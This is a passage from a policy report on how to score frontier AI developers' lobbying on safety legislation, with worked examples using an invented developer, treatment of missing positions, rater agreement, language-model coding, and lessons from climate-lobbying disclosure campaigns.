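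| Benchmark | If a company has promised very little | If a company opposes a bad bill |
|---|---|---|
| Own commitments | It can hardly be inconsistent | It does well if the bill falls short of what it has said it supports |
| Seoul commitments | All five developers signed, so all can do badly | The text gives little guidance on bills |
| EU Code | It can do badly even if it refused to sign | It does well only if its objection leaves the Code's duties intact |
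| Expert panel | It can do badly | The result depends on what the panel thinks of the bill |

Publishing two alignment scores would be best, one comparing lobbying with the company's own commitments and one comparing it with an external benchmark. A company with few promises might then score high on the first and low on the second, and readers would see why. Averaging the two would hide this. The panel would be most useful for settling disputed cases, with published reasons.

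### When a company is right to oppose a bill

Analysts who score companies on a scale from "opposes" to "supports" treat every bill as an improvement. They can avoid this by scoring how each company request would affect a fixed list of safety duties. The list could come from the Seoul commitments and the Code: assessing risks before release, setting thresholds, publishing a framework, protecting models from theft and reporting serious incidents. If a company endorsed a bill but asked legislators to delete incident reporting, that request would get a negative score. A company would get a positive score for opposing a weak federal bill because it would override stronger state duties.

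For example, Anthropic's objection to a new state regulator in SB 1047 would score 0, because the list doesn't cover which agency should be in charge. Anthropic also asked to remove most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. That request is harder to score because the duties would have stayed in the bill, but developers would have had less reason to obey them. Analysts should treat enforcement as part of the duty and score the request −1.

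A company that opposes a bill because it prefers something better should get credit only if it has proposed a specific alternative to legislators who could act on it. OpenAI's 2024 call for a federal framework would not count, since California's legislators couldn't pass one. A developer that sent Illinois legislators wording for state-run tests to replace the audits would deserve at least a 0.

Analysts can score CCIA's letters once against an external benchmark and use the result for every member. To score them against companies' own commitments, analysts would have to compare the letters with each member's promises separately, because a trade association usually has no safety framework of its own. For example, CCIA's request for a veto of SB 315 would conflict more directly with a member's promise of independent audits than with a framework that never mentions them.

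### Does support for regulation mainly serve large companies?

Some critics would object to giving companies any credit for supporting AI laws, because they think the companies want rules that will hold back competitors. The general argument appears in the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation. As Carvão and colleagues summarise it, rules tend to protect firms because a few firms with a great deal at stake have a stronger incentive to influence the rules than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this argument to technology companies that call for regulation, arguing that they can "convert public fears into private moats".

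*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains that complying with a rule involves large fixed costs, which big companies can afford more easily. For example, an audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 20% at one earning $10 million.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when legal shops were closed. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this view, a company can profit from rules that the advocates sincerely want.

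David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, has repeatedly made the charge against Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Dario Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". In October, he objected more specifically to Anthropic's draft bill, which treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote in a post that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups (reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

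The threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, and more companies will pass it as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic's published framework, which its staff said they were turning into legislative text, covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Small start-ups would therefore be exempt however much computing power they used.

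Amodei has rejected the idea that regulation must concentrate power in a few companies, calling the usual Silicon Valley view "an overly simplified picture of the world". According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly stressed that rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. His company would benefit if people believed him, so the exemptions in the bills it supports are better evidence than his assurances.

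Those exemptions weaken the charge considerably. The state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the company with $10 million in the example above would not pay for an audit. A company just over the line might still have a fair complaint, because it would face much the same duties as Google with a tiny fraction of its revenue.

Weak regulation also seems to be the more common worry among the people Wei and colleagues interviewed. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One argued that AI companies had not yet made enough commercial progress to need protection, an argument that is now out of date. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of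 dollars. That argument still holds, because a start-up that can't afford the computers would be shut out even without an audit requirement.

A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a subtler reason for large companies to support a law. They may want it to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. This could explain some of the praise for SB 53, since all the main US developers already publish safety frameworks. It explains OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 less well, since SB 315 will make them pay for a new yearly audit.

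The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* searched 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate influence, and found 249 matching cases. The study shows that reporters often described such tactics at these events, but it can't show how often companies succeeded. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as requiring both industry influence and a policy outcome that harms the public interest.

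An alignment score measures what a company asked for, and a letter supporting audits can help a bill pass whatever the company's reasons for sending it. Motives matter more when someone wants to predict whether the support will last. To help with that, a tracker can note beside each positive entry whether the law would bind the company and whether it would require anything the company doesn't already do. Support for a law that would require nothing new of the company is a poor guide to how the company will lobby on a stricter one.

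Scorers can also check whether a developer lobbies for or against liability for AI companies. Even Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline these companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. OpenAI did worse than Anthropic on this test in Illinois, where OpenAI backed SB 3444, a liability shield that Anthropic opposed.

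### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented frontier developer with four pieces of evidence on its record. The weight of each piece combines its type of source, importance and age.

| Evidence | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking a governor to sign a bill on safety frameworks | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| Chief executive's speech in favour of AI safety laws | +1 | 2 | +2 |
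| Letter supporting a federal bill if legislators weaken its audits | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Three-year-old testimony against a bill on incident reporting | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Total | | 10 | +1 |

The weighted average is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. The organization score is therefore 25 × (0.1 + 2) = 52.5, just above neutral.

Larkfield belongs to two trade associations. It has a board seat at the first, a powerful group that opposes most AI safety bills and scores 20. The strength of the relationship is 9 and the group's influence is 8, giving a product of 72. Larkfield is an ordinary member of the second association, which scores 60. The strength of that relationship is 3 and the group's influence is 5, giving a product of 15.

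The relationship score is (20 × 72 + 60 × 15) ÷ (72 + 15) = 2,340 ÷ 87, or 26.9. It is close to the first association's score of 20 because that association has almost five times the weight of the second.

If W is 0.3, the overall score is 0.7 × 52.5 + 0.3 × 26.9 = 44.8. On LobbyMap's scale, Larkfield's associations alone move it from a mixed record to an increasingly obstructive one. Any W above about 0.1 would have brought the score below 50.

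Other reasonable choices give very different results:

| Weights on the four items | Organization score (W = 0) | W = 0.1 | W = 0.3 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above: 3, 2, 3, 2 | 52.5 | 49.9 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| All equal | 50.0 | 47.7 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| Letter to the governor doubled: 6, 2, 3, 2 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 52.5 | 45.2 |
| Testimony doubled: 3, 2, 3, 4 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 35.3 |

The same evidence produces scores from 35.3 to 63.5. InfluenceMap converts overall scores into letter grades, most of them five points wide, so Larkfield could get anything from an E+ to a C. Such narrow grades would be misleading with so few items. A tracker should publish the range and let readers try their own weights.

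W needs particular caution because a high value would penalise OpenAI and Anthropic for TechNet's criticism of the audits in SB 315, a bill that both companies supported. LobbyMap's strength rating partly addresses this. If Larkfield publicly rejected the first association's position and its strength rating fell from 9 to 4, its relationship score would rise to 32.8 and its overall score to 46.6. That is a gain of less than two points, perhaps too little to persuade a company to criticise its own association. Publishing the organization and relationship scores separately would make W unnecessary for most readers.

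The score also depends on the benchmark. Suppose Larkfield has never promised to report incidents. Its testimony then breaks no promise, but still counts against it under an external benchmark that includes incident reporting. Without that item, the remaining three average 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, which gives an own-commitment score of 65.6 for direct lobbying. The external score stays at 52.5. Readers can see from the gap that Larkfield's promises cover less than the external benchmark does.

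### Points for disclosure

The disclosure score needs no view about which laws are good. It can use the eight fields of the disclosure standard, with 100 points divided among them:

| Field | Points |
|---|---|
| Position on each bill | 20 |
| Amendments sought | 20 |
| Text sent to officials | 15 |
| Associations | 15 |
| Payments to lobbyists, think tanks and coalitions | 10 |
| Annual review | 10 |
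| Political spending | 5 |
| Board committee and executive responsible | 5 |

The first three fields get 55 points because outsiders have the most trouble finding this information elsewhere. Political spending gets only 5 because campaign finance records already show most of it. These weights are a judgement too, and a tracker should publish them with the scores.

In the first three fields, a company earns points in proportion to how many of the bills on the tracker's list it covers. If the list has 12 bills and the company gives its position on nine, it gets 15 of the 20 points for positions. "We did not lobby on this bill" counts as a full answer. The tracker must draw up the list itself, using the disclosure standard's rule on which bills to cover. In the other fields, a complete entry earns full points and a partial one earns half. Late entries earn half the points they would have earned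 on time.

A company should earn points only for information it publishes voluntarily. Anthropic would get none for its draft federal bill, because readers learned about it from *Politico*. No company would get points for the federal spending totals that the law requires it to file.

The tracker also has to check whether companies' entries are true. InfluenceMap assesses the accuracy of companies' climate lobbying reports separately from the quality of their internal reviews. In the AI scheme, an entry that conflicts with a leaked letter or a committee record should receive no points until the company corrects or explains it.

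### Why the two scores must stay apart

The next two companies are also invented. The first, an open opponent, publishes everything except an annual review, and every letter it sends opposes a safety bill. It gets 90 for disclosure and 0 for alignment. The second, a silent firm, publishes nothing, and nobody has found any evidence of its positions. It gets 0 for disclosure and no alignment score.

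If a tracker averaged the two scores, the open opponent would get 45. A reader could easily mistake that for a mixed record like Larkfield's, although the opponent has opposed every bill. For the silent firm, the tracker would have to invent an alignment score before averaging. If it used a neutral 50, the open opponent could raise its alignment score from 0 to 50 by keeping its letters secret.

Mixing disclosure into the alignment score causes a similar problem. InfluenceMap's older page includes questions about transparency in the same grid as questions about policy, and a company that discloses very little about its lobbying gets −1 on them. Suppose an AI tracker copied this with ten policy questions and two disclosure questions, all weighted equally. A company that openly opposed every safety policy would get −2 on the ten and +2 on the two, for an average of −1.33 and a score of 16.7.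 A company that disclosed so little that its policy positions were unknown would have only its two disclosure scores of −1, for a score of 25. It would therefore rank as friendlier to safety laws than the open opponent.

LobbyMap's minimum for engagement intensity would probably keep the silent firm from being scored at all, and InfluenceMap now publishes separate scorecards for disclosure. An AI tracker should do the same from the start and print the results side by side. The open opponent would get "disclosure 90, alignment 0" and the silent firm would get "disclosure 0, alignment not scored." If a leaked letter later showed that the silent firm had asked a legislator to delete an audit clause, analysts could enter the letter as the firm's first alignment evidence, but its disclosure score would stay at 0.

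## How few firms and missing positions limit the scores

Most real developers fall somewhere between the open opponent and the silent firm. They publish positions on some bills but not others, so a tracker needs a rule for scoring missing positions. The rule matters more for AI than for climate policy because AI has so few companies and bills that one missing position can change a company's rank.

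### What one unknown position does to a score

On LobbyMap, InfluenceMap shares an empty cell's weight among the other cells in its row so that the gap doesn't affect the score. This works well when only one source is missing. A company that never mentions carbon taxes on social media may still have answered a government consultation about them, and InfluenceMap often has hundreds of items on a company. But in an AI tracker, a row would usually be a single bill. If a company has taken no position on the bill, the whole row is empty, and its weight can only go to other bills.

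Larkfield, the invented developer, had four pieces of evidence with a total weight of 10 and an organization score of 52.5. Suppose the tracker adds a bill on protecting models from theft, with a weight of 5, and nobody can find Larkfield's position on it. If x is that position on the scale from −2 to +2, Larkfield's true average is (1 + 5x) ÷ 15.

- If Larkfield opposes the bill, the average is −9 ÷ 15 = −0.6 and the score is 35.0.
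- If it strongly supports the bill, the average is 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73 and the score is 68.3.

The two scores are 33.3 points apart because the new bill carries a third of the total weight. The width of the range in points equals the percentage of the weight assigned to missing positions. Suppose a tracker gave equal weight to the EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and federal preemption. xAI's range would be 83 points wide if Elon Musk's post supporting SB 1047 counted as the company's position, and 100 if it didn't. The range would be 50 points wide for Google DeepMind, 33 for both Meta and Anthropic, and zero for OpenAI. OpenAI's record is complete only because it praised two of the laws after they had passed. If the tracker considered that praise too weak to count, OpenAI's range would be 33 points wide.

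The missing positions probably aren't a random sample. In 2023, Morio and Manning turned part of LobbyMap's archive into a dataset and found that the companies' recorded positions leaned towards support, which they suggest is because companies want to protect their reputations (*An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*). If AI developers behave the same way, the positions they keep private will tend to be worse than the ones they publish, and a score that ignores the gaps will be too high.

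When a company's position on a bill is missing, its general public statements are a poor substitute. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,917 public stances by 836 large companies on nine partisan issues, such as climate change and gun control. The stances were only weakly related to the companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and companies tended to take them when an issue was in the news. The finding may not fully apply to AI developers, because AI safety laws are central to their business, while few of the nine issues were central to the business of the companies studied. It is still a good reason not to infer a position on SB 315 from a chief executive's speech about responsible AI.

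Statisticians often estimate missing data from similar cases. That might be possible with hundreds of companies, but it would hardly work with five developers whose known positions differ as much as Anthropic's and Meta's.

### Ignore the gap, penalise it or publish the range

The table shows what Larkfield gains or loses by staying silent on the new bill.

| Treatment | Score while silent | If Larkfield really opposes the bill | If it really supports the bill strongly |
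|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | 52.5 | Silence gains it 17.5 points | Silence costs it 15.8 points |
| Count the gap as opposition | 35.0 | Silence makes no difference | Silence costs it 33.3 points |
| Publish the range | 35.0 to 68.3 | Readers can't tell that the low end is right | Readers can't tell that the high end is right |

Ignoring missing positions rewards a company for hiding any position that would score below its existing average. The company can do this without lying, by publishing the letters it is proud of and making its other requests by phone.

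Counting a missing position as opposition removes that reward, because any company whose real position is better than outright opposition can raise its score by publishing it. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon did something similar in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), their study of ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. When a rater had no data on a company in some category, they entered a zero, which they acknowledge assumes poor performance. But they did this to keep incomplete records in a statistical analysis, not to grade the companies in public.

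In a public tracker the same rule would be unfair. A developer that never lobbied on the theft bill would drop from 52.5 to 35.0, which would amount to accusing it of opposition without any evidence. The rule would also make the alignment score depend on disclosure again. And it would be easy to avoid, because a press release welcoming the bill's goals might earn a +1. That would raise Larkfield's score to 60.0, even if its lobbyists were asking for the main duty to be removed.

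Publishing the range is the best of the three because it doesn't require guessing what the company wants. The company can narrow the range only by disclosing its position. An opponent still has little reason to do so, because "35.0 to 68.3" looks better than 35.0. Journalists may also quote the middle of the range, 51.7, which is almost the same as the score that ignores the gap. The tracker should therefore leave out the midpoint and print the disclosure score, which is lower when a company withholds its position, next to the range.

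Coders need a separate rule for evasive statements. On LobbyMap's scale, a 0 can mean that the analysts can't tell whether a company supports a policy. If a tracker entered a 0 every time a developer wrote that it was "studying the bill", Larkfield's range would shrink to a single score of 51.7, even though nobody had learned anything more about its positions. Coders should give a 0 only if the company declares itself neutral or asks for changes that roughly balance out, and should otherwise treat the position as unknown.

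### Ranking a handful of companies

InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Scores* now ranks 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its July 2026 edition, and only five of them are the frontier developers discussed here. Mistakes in individual scores matter less in a large group because averaging partly cancels them out.

Suppose every company's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible for a small record. If a second coder gave Larkfield's letter to the governor +1 instead of +2, Larkfield's score would fall by 7.5 points, from 52.5 to 45.0.

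The average for a sector of 50 companies would then have an error of 8 ÷ √50, or about 1.1 points, so InfluenceMap could compare carmakers with electricity companies fairly safely even if many individual scores were somewhat wrong. But the difference between the average for Google and Meta and the average for OpenAI and Anthropic would have an error of 8 points, so averaging would help very little.

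Ranking two individual companies is harder still. If their true scores are 60 and 50, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 points. The true gap of 10 points is 0.88 standard deviations, so if the errors are normally distributed, the tracker would rank the two companies in the wrong order about 19% of the time.

| True gap between two companies | Chance of the right order |
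|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% |
| 10 points | 81% |
| 20 points | 96% |

For five companies with scores each 10 points from the next, the chance that the whole table is in the right order is less than half. These figures cover only errors in scoring known positions. Missing positions add more uncertainty, which can easily be larger.

One new bill can also reorder the table without any error. Suppose a rival of Larkfield's has a score of 62.5, also from evidence with a total weight of 10. If Larkfield then strongly supports the theft bill and the rival opposes it, Larkfield rises to 68.3 and the rival falls to 41.7. The change may be right, because the companies did take opposite sides, but whoever chooses the bills has a lot of power over the ranking.

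With so few companies, each one's policy team can also read its whole file and dispute every judgement in it. This will catch real mistakes, but a company has no reason to report one in its own favour, so if only the companies check the scores, corrections will tend to raise the scores.

### How often human raters agree

The best evidence on how much raters disagree comes from ESG ratings. Berg and colleagues compared six leading agencies' ratings of the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

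They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the six agencies' ratings and got 0.55. Alpha equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Berg and colleagues then sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in how agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of it, differences in what they covered for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%. A lobbying score built on a few items, like Larkfield's, is much more sensitive to its weights, because one letter can account for a third of the total. But even if the weights were settled, deciding how to score each letter would remain the harder problem.

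Lobbying was one of the categories where the agencies' scores agreed poorly. Only three of the six agencies covered it, and the scores from two of those, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG, were negatively correlated. The agencies disagreed even on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, which should be easy to look up. The correlation there was 0.59.

An agency that scored a company highly in one category also tended to score it highly in others, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The effect is a particular problem for a small tracker. A coder who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company might read an ambiguous letter from it generously and read the same words from Meta as hostile. Hiding the company's name would help in principle, but anyone who follows AI policy would recognise most of the letters. The errors in a company's scores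 would then add up instead of cancelling out, and the 81% figure would be too optimistic.

Still, the ESG agencies used different definitions and different data, so two coders who read the same letter with the same instructions should agree more often than the agencies did. InfluenceMap gives its analysts such instructions for each cell of the grid. For example, an older version of its guidelines gives +1 for a statement supporting renewable energy legislation and +2 for an action such as writing to a policymaker in support of emissions standards.

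InfluenceMap designed the system to give results that are "identical and replicable regardless of who engages in the scoring process". Its published methodology doesn't report how often two analysts gave the same item the same score, which would show whether the design works. AI trackers should publish that figure from the start.

### Language models as coders

Morio and Manning tested whether language models can reproduce LobbyMap's scores. They trained models on the older documents in a dataset of 10,604 and tested them on 2,354 documents from 2022 onwards. A model had to find the pages with relevant evidence, identify the policy question and classify the company's position on the five-point scale.

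Each model received an F-score, which is high only if the model finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. The best model scored 57.3% when it only had to get the position right for the document, and 31.5% when it also had to find exactly the right pages. A baseline that always answered "supporting" scored 36.8% and 17.5% on the same two tests. *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey of the field published two years later, calls these results "quite low" (*Detecting Greenwashing* (2025)).

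A frequent mistake was to read "no position or mixed position" as support. In a tracker of AI lobbying, that mistake would mean recording a polite letter full of reservations as an endorsement.

Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, used newer models on InfluenceMap's data. When they gave a small model the passage that a human analyst had chosen, its score matched the analyst's 34.5% of the time and was within one point, on the same side of neutral, 67.3% of the time. When the system had to find the passage itself, these figures fell slightly, to 30.9% and 63.6%. They don't state how many items the percentages are based on. In a separate test on 2,018 items from ten companies, larger models did better than smaller ones.

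In one example that Kolli and colleagues used to instruct the model, the coal company Peabody wrote that it "supports adoption" of a US rule on power plant emissions. The correct score was −2, because the rule was a replacement for the Clean Power Plan, an earlier climate rule. An AI company's support for a weak federal bill that overrides state laws is hard to score for the same reason. The coder has to know what the bill would replace, and the letter may not mention it.

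These results don't show what the best models of late 2026 could do, since the model used for the 34.5% figure was small even for 2025. They also compare a model with a single analyst, so some of the mismatches may be the analyst's mistakes, and the test can't show how many.

Models do much better at finding evidence. Conway and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to search about 52,000 news stories and press releases for public stances. When people checked a random 200 of the stances it found, 3.5% were not stances. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 7%. Comparisons with other lists suggested that the method missed fewer than 10% of real stances. But the people were checking whether a company had taken a stance, which is much easier than judging how strongly it supported a particular clause.

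Finding evidence is also the task where a tracker most needs a model's help. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) collected PDF documents from the websites of groups in the EU's lobbying register and estimated, from reading a random 200, that only about 25% contained policy positions. The rest included product brochures and user manuals. A model could discard most of the irrelevant documents, and with only five developers to cover, human coders could score everything left by hand.

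If a tracker lets models suggest scores, *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) offers useful precautions. It used a panel of language models to score the environmental positions in party manifestos for the 2024 EU elections. The researchers allowed the models to give no score and asked for a supporting quotation with each score. They also published their instructions, code and scripts for checking the results.

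AI policy adds a conflict of interest that climate policy doesn't have, because many of the strongest models come from the companies the tracker would score. Even if Claude scored Anthropic's letters fairly, OpenAI would have an obvious reason to complain. A tracker should use models from several developers, including one that isn't on its list, and publish how each model scored its own developer.

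### Safeguards against error and gaming

**Double coding.** Two people should score every item separately, using the same written instructions, and a third should settle any disagreement. The tracker should publish both original scores, along with the percentage of matches and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters because two coders who both use one score for most items will often match by chance. With only 30 entries, one for each of five companies on each of six laws, the agreement rate is also uncertain. If the coders matched on 24 entries, or 80%, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

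LobbyMap documents its scores well. For each one, it publishes the exact quotation, an analyst's comment, a link to the source and a dated copy in case the original disappears. An AI tracker should also give the date it last searched for each missing position. InfluenceMap updates the profiles of less active companies only once a year, which would be too slow for an AI tracker. A less active developer might endorse a bill in June and still have a blank entry the next spring.

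InfluenceMap accepts comments on its scores at any time and discusses its assessments with more than 200 companies and associations a year. An AI tracker could give developers a right of reply by sending each one its draft entries two weeks before publication and asking it to fill any blanks. If the developer doesn't answer, the entry should read "asked, no reply". The tracker should print any objection beside the score but change the score only in response to evidence it can publish. Advocacy groups and rival companies should be able to comment on the same terms, since they are likely to notice when a score is too generous.

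The compilers should choose the bills and their weights before they look at the companies' positions. Otherwise they could make OpenAI look better by tracking SB 315 and leaving out SB 3444, or worse by doing the opposite, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. When important bills appear mid-session, the compilers can add them under a written rule, for example when a bill passes its first committee, and show the scores with and without the additions until the next edition.

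All of a company's statements on one bill should share that bill's weight, so that a developer can't improve its score by publishing ten blog posts in support of a bill or by endorsing minor bills that aren't on the list.

Companies will eventually adapt to any fixed method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard for ESG ratings partly because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. A lobbying tracker can reduce this risk by releasing its data in a form others can use to build competing scores.

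Each alignment score should carry a confidence label based on how much of the total weight comes from known positions. The cut-offs below are suggestions.

| Label | Share of weight known | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% or more | Score if nothing is missing, otherwise a range |
| Medium | 50% to 79% | Range only |
| Low | Under 50% | No score, only the individual entries |

A label should drop one level if the two coders disagreed about whether the company supported or opposed a heavily weighted bill. Larkfield, with two-thirds of the weight known, would get a medium label and a range. On the six laws with equal weights, Anthropic, Meta and (barely) Google DeepMind would also get a medium label and a range. OpenAI would get a high label, or a medium one if its late praise didn't count, and xAI would get no score.

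The tracker should also drop numbered ranks. It should place one company above another only if their ranges don't overlap and the gap between them is larger than a coding error could easily produce. With errors of 8 points per company, that means a gap of about 20 points. Several developers would probably share a place, and a company that wanted a higher one could publish its missing positions.

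## Whether disclosure and public scoring change corporate lobbying

Developers could ignore the tracker. Investors have for years pressed companies to disclose their climate lobbying and political spending, and those campaigns are the best available guide to how AI developers might respond.

A campaign can succeed by getting companies to publish more about their lobbying, change or leave their trade associations, or ask governments for different things. The evidence of success is fairly good for publication, thin for trade associations and weakest for what companies ask of governments.

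### Publishing more

Shareholders in US companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, but companies often negotiate to avoid them. In the 2022 season, investors filed more than 20 proposals in the US and Canada asking companies to align their climate lobbying with the Paris Agreement. Hodgson and Rembert report that only four went to a vote and that investors withdrew the rest, about 80%, after companies committed to make progress. This is the investors' own account, and it doesn't show what the companies did after making those commitments.

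Assessments of the companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that presses the world's largest corporate emitters to act on climate change, give some idea of what companies do after such promises. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that a record 69 of the 165 target companies were reporting on how they handled conflicts with their associations in 2024. But only 1% published a detailed and accurate account of their lobbying, the same share as in 2023, so most of the companies that reported on these conflicts did not fully disclose what they asked governments for.

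The number of reviews then stopped growing. According to Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025), 39% of target companies (about 64 of 164) had published one. The figure was 69% in Europe, where investors had run a campaign specifically on lobbying. That campaign may have helped, but European companies also face different laws and politics.

The companies that improve their reporting may be those that needed the least persuading. In InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement*, Isabella Wolday-Myers, who leads the think tank's investor work, says progress on reporting seems to come mostly from companies already lobbying for policies in line with climate science. An AI disclosure standard could attract the same kind of company first. For example, Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has less to fear from publishing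 its position on that bill than Google has from publishing one on SB 315.

*Proxies for Politics* (2025), by the law professors Jill Fisch and Adriana Robertson, has better evidence because it compares companies that received proposals with companies that didn't. They collected the proposals on political disclosure submitted to S&P 500 companies from 2014 to 2023, including those that investors withdrew. They looked at how each company's score on the CPA-Zicklin Index, which rates political disclosure out of 100, changed in the following year. The Center for Political Accountability, which co-produces the index, also helps investors choose which companies to target and writes a model proposal for them.

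| Proposal the company received | Change in score, compared with companies that received none |
|---|---|
| Linked to the Center, withdrawn | +6.4 points |
| Linked to the Center, put to a vote | +5.9 points |
| Not linked to the Center, withdrawn | No clear change |
| Not linked to the Center, put to a vote | +2.1 points |

The average score was about 48.5, so a six-point gain is meaningful, but Fisch and Robertson do not claim that the proposals caused it. The Center's proposals tend to go to companies that score worse than their peers, which have the most room to improve. Some of their interviewees said, more cynically, that choosing low scorers makes the Center look effective, because moving from 0 to 20 is much easier than moving from 80 to 100.

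Fisch and Robertson's data on lobbying disclosure come from a single point in time, summer 2024. Of the 35 companies that had received a lobbying proposal in the previous two years, 31 (89%) published something that at least mentioned lobbying, compared with 50.5% of the other 465 companies. The proposals may not explain all of this difference, because some of the 31 may have been disclosing before anyone asked them to. The standard was also low, since a list of the trade associations a company belonged to was enough to count.

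A more rigorous study, *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?* (Hastreiter 2024, a working paper updated in August 2025), found that Climate Action 100+ had no detectable effect on the share of its targets' annual reports that dealt with climate change. Hastreiter used a language model to measure that share for 137 targets and 288 other companies from 2014 to 2022. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in targeted companies with the change in similar companies that weren't targeted, to remove trends that affect both groups. Climate content grew in both. The coalition chose its first 100 targets purely by their emissions, and they couldn't opt out, so investors could not have picked companies that were about to improve anyway.

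The two results are compatible because Fisch and Robertson measured specific items that investors had asked for, while Hastreiter measured how much companies wrote about a broad subject in one type of document. Companies may be more willing to publish a list of payments when asked for one than to rewrite their annual reports. If so, asking Google for its position on SB 315 should work better than asking it to be more open about AI policy. But the more encouraging result comes from the weaker study design, so some of the apparent effect may not be real.

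### Changing or leaving associations

Several oil companies have left trade associations over climate policy. In 2019 Shell published a review of 19 associations and said it would leave the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' group. BP left the same group and two others in 2020, and Total left the American Petroleum Institute in 2021. All three cited disagreements over climate policy as a reason, and investors had been pressing them on the subject. Company reviews can therefore lead to exits, but Shell and BP stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, the larger and more powerful lobby.

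Hodgson and Rembert write that almost every company in talks with investors thought it belonged to at least one group that opposed its climate goals, but stayed for other benefits, such as the group's lobbying on tax or trade.

InfluenceMap attributes most of the improvement in its 2024 lobbying scores to what companies did through their associations. Such a score can rise because a company left a group, publicly disagreed with one, or belonged to one that softened its position. Only the first two are clearly the company's own actions. In 2025, Climate Action 100+ reported a two-point fall in the share of companies whose associations' lobbying aligned with the Paris goals.

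Associations in Europe have changed more slowly than their members. e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds* describes an InfluenceMap study in which the share of associations at least partly aligned with climate goals rose from 2% in 2019 to 12% in 2025, still far below the share for individual companies. The article suggests that associations may listen most to their loudest members, or that companies may use associations to make requests they would rather not make themselves. The second explanation would be a problem for a tracker, because it would mean that companies' own records had improved partly by shifting awkward requests to associations.

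### Lobbying differently

The longest comparable record of lobbying under investor pressure is also from Climate Action 100+, based on InfluenceMap's assessments.

| Lobbying compared with the Paris goals | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Partly aligned | 66% | 72% | 74% |
| Not aligned | 29% | 23% | 23% |

InfluenceMap credits investor pressure with contributing to the improvement in 2024, when about ten companies moved out of the bottom group. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show what those companies would have done without the pressure. It also supplies the campaign's evidence and measures the campaign's success. The fall from 4% to 2% in the top row involves only about three companies, so it is weak evidence too.

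A similar campaign in Canada also produced modest changes. Climate Engagement Canada's *New 2025 CEC Benchmark Company Assessments Show Trend of Status Quo* reports that six of 40 companies improved their direct lobbying scores between 2024 and 2025.

The change in Europe was much larger. Velyka reports in *The share of climate-oriented European companies has increased 7.5 times* that InfluenceMap found 23% of 200 large European companies lobbied in line with climate goals in 2025, up from 3% in 2019. The share working against those goals fell from 34% to 13%. Scoring may have contributed, but so may new EU climate laws, cheaper renewable energy and the growth of businesses that profit from both. InfluenceMap also scored North American oil and gas companies, which remained the worst performers among the coalition's targets, so scoring alone can't explain why the two groups behaved so differently.

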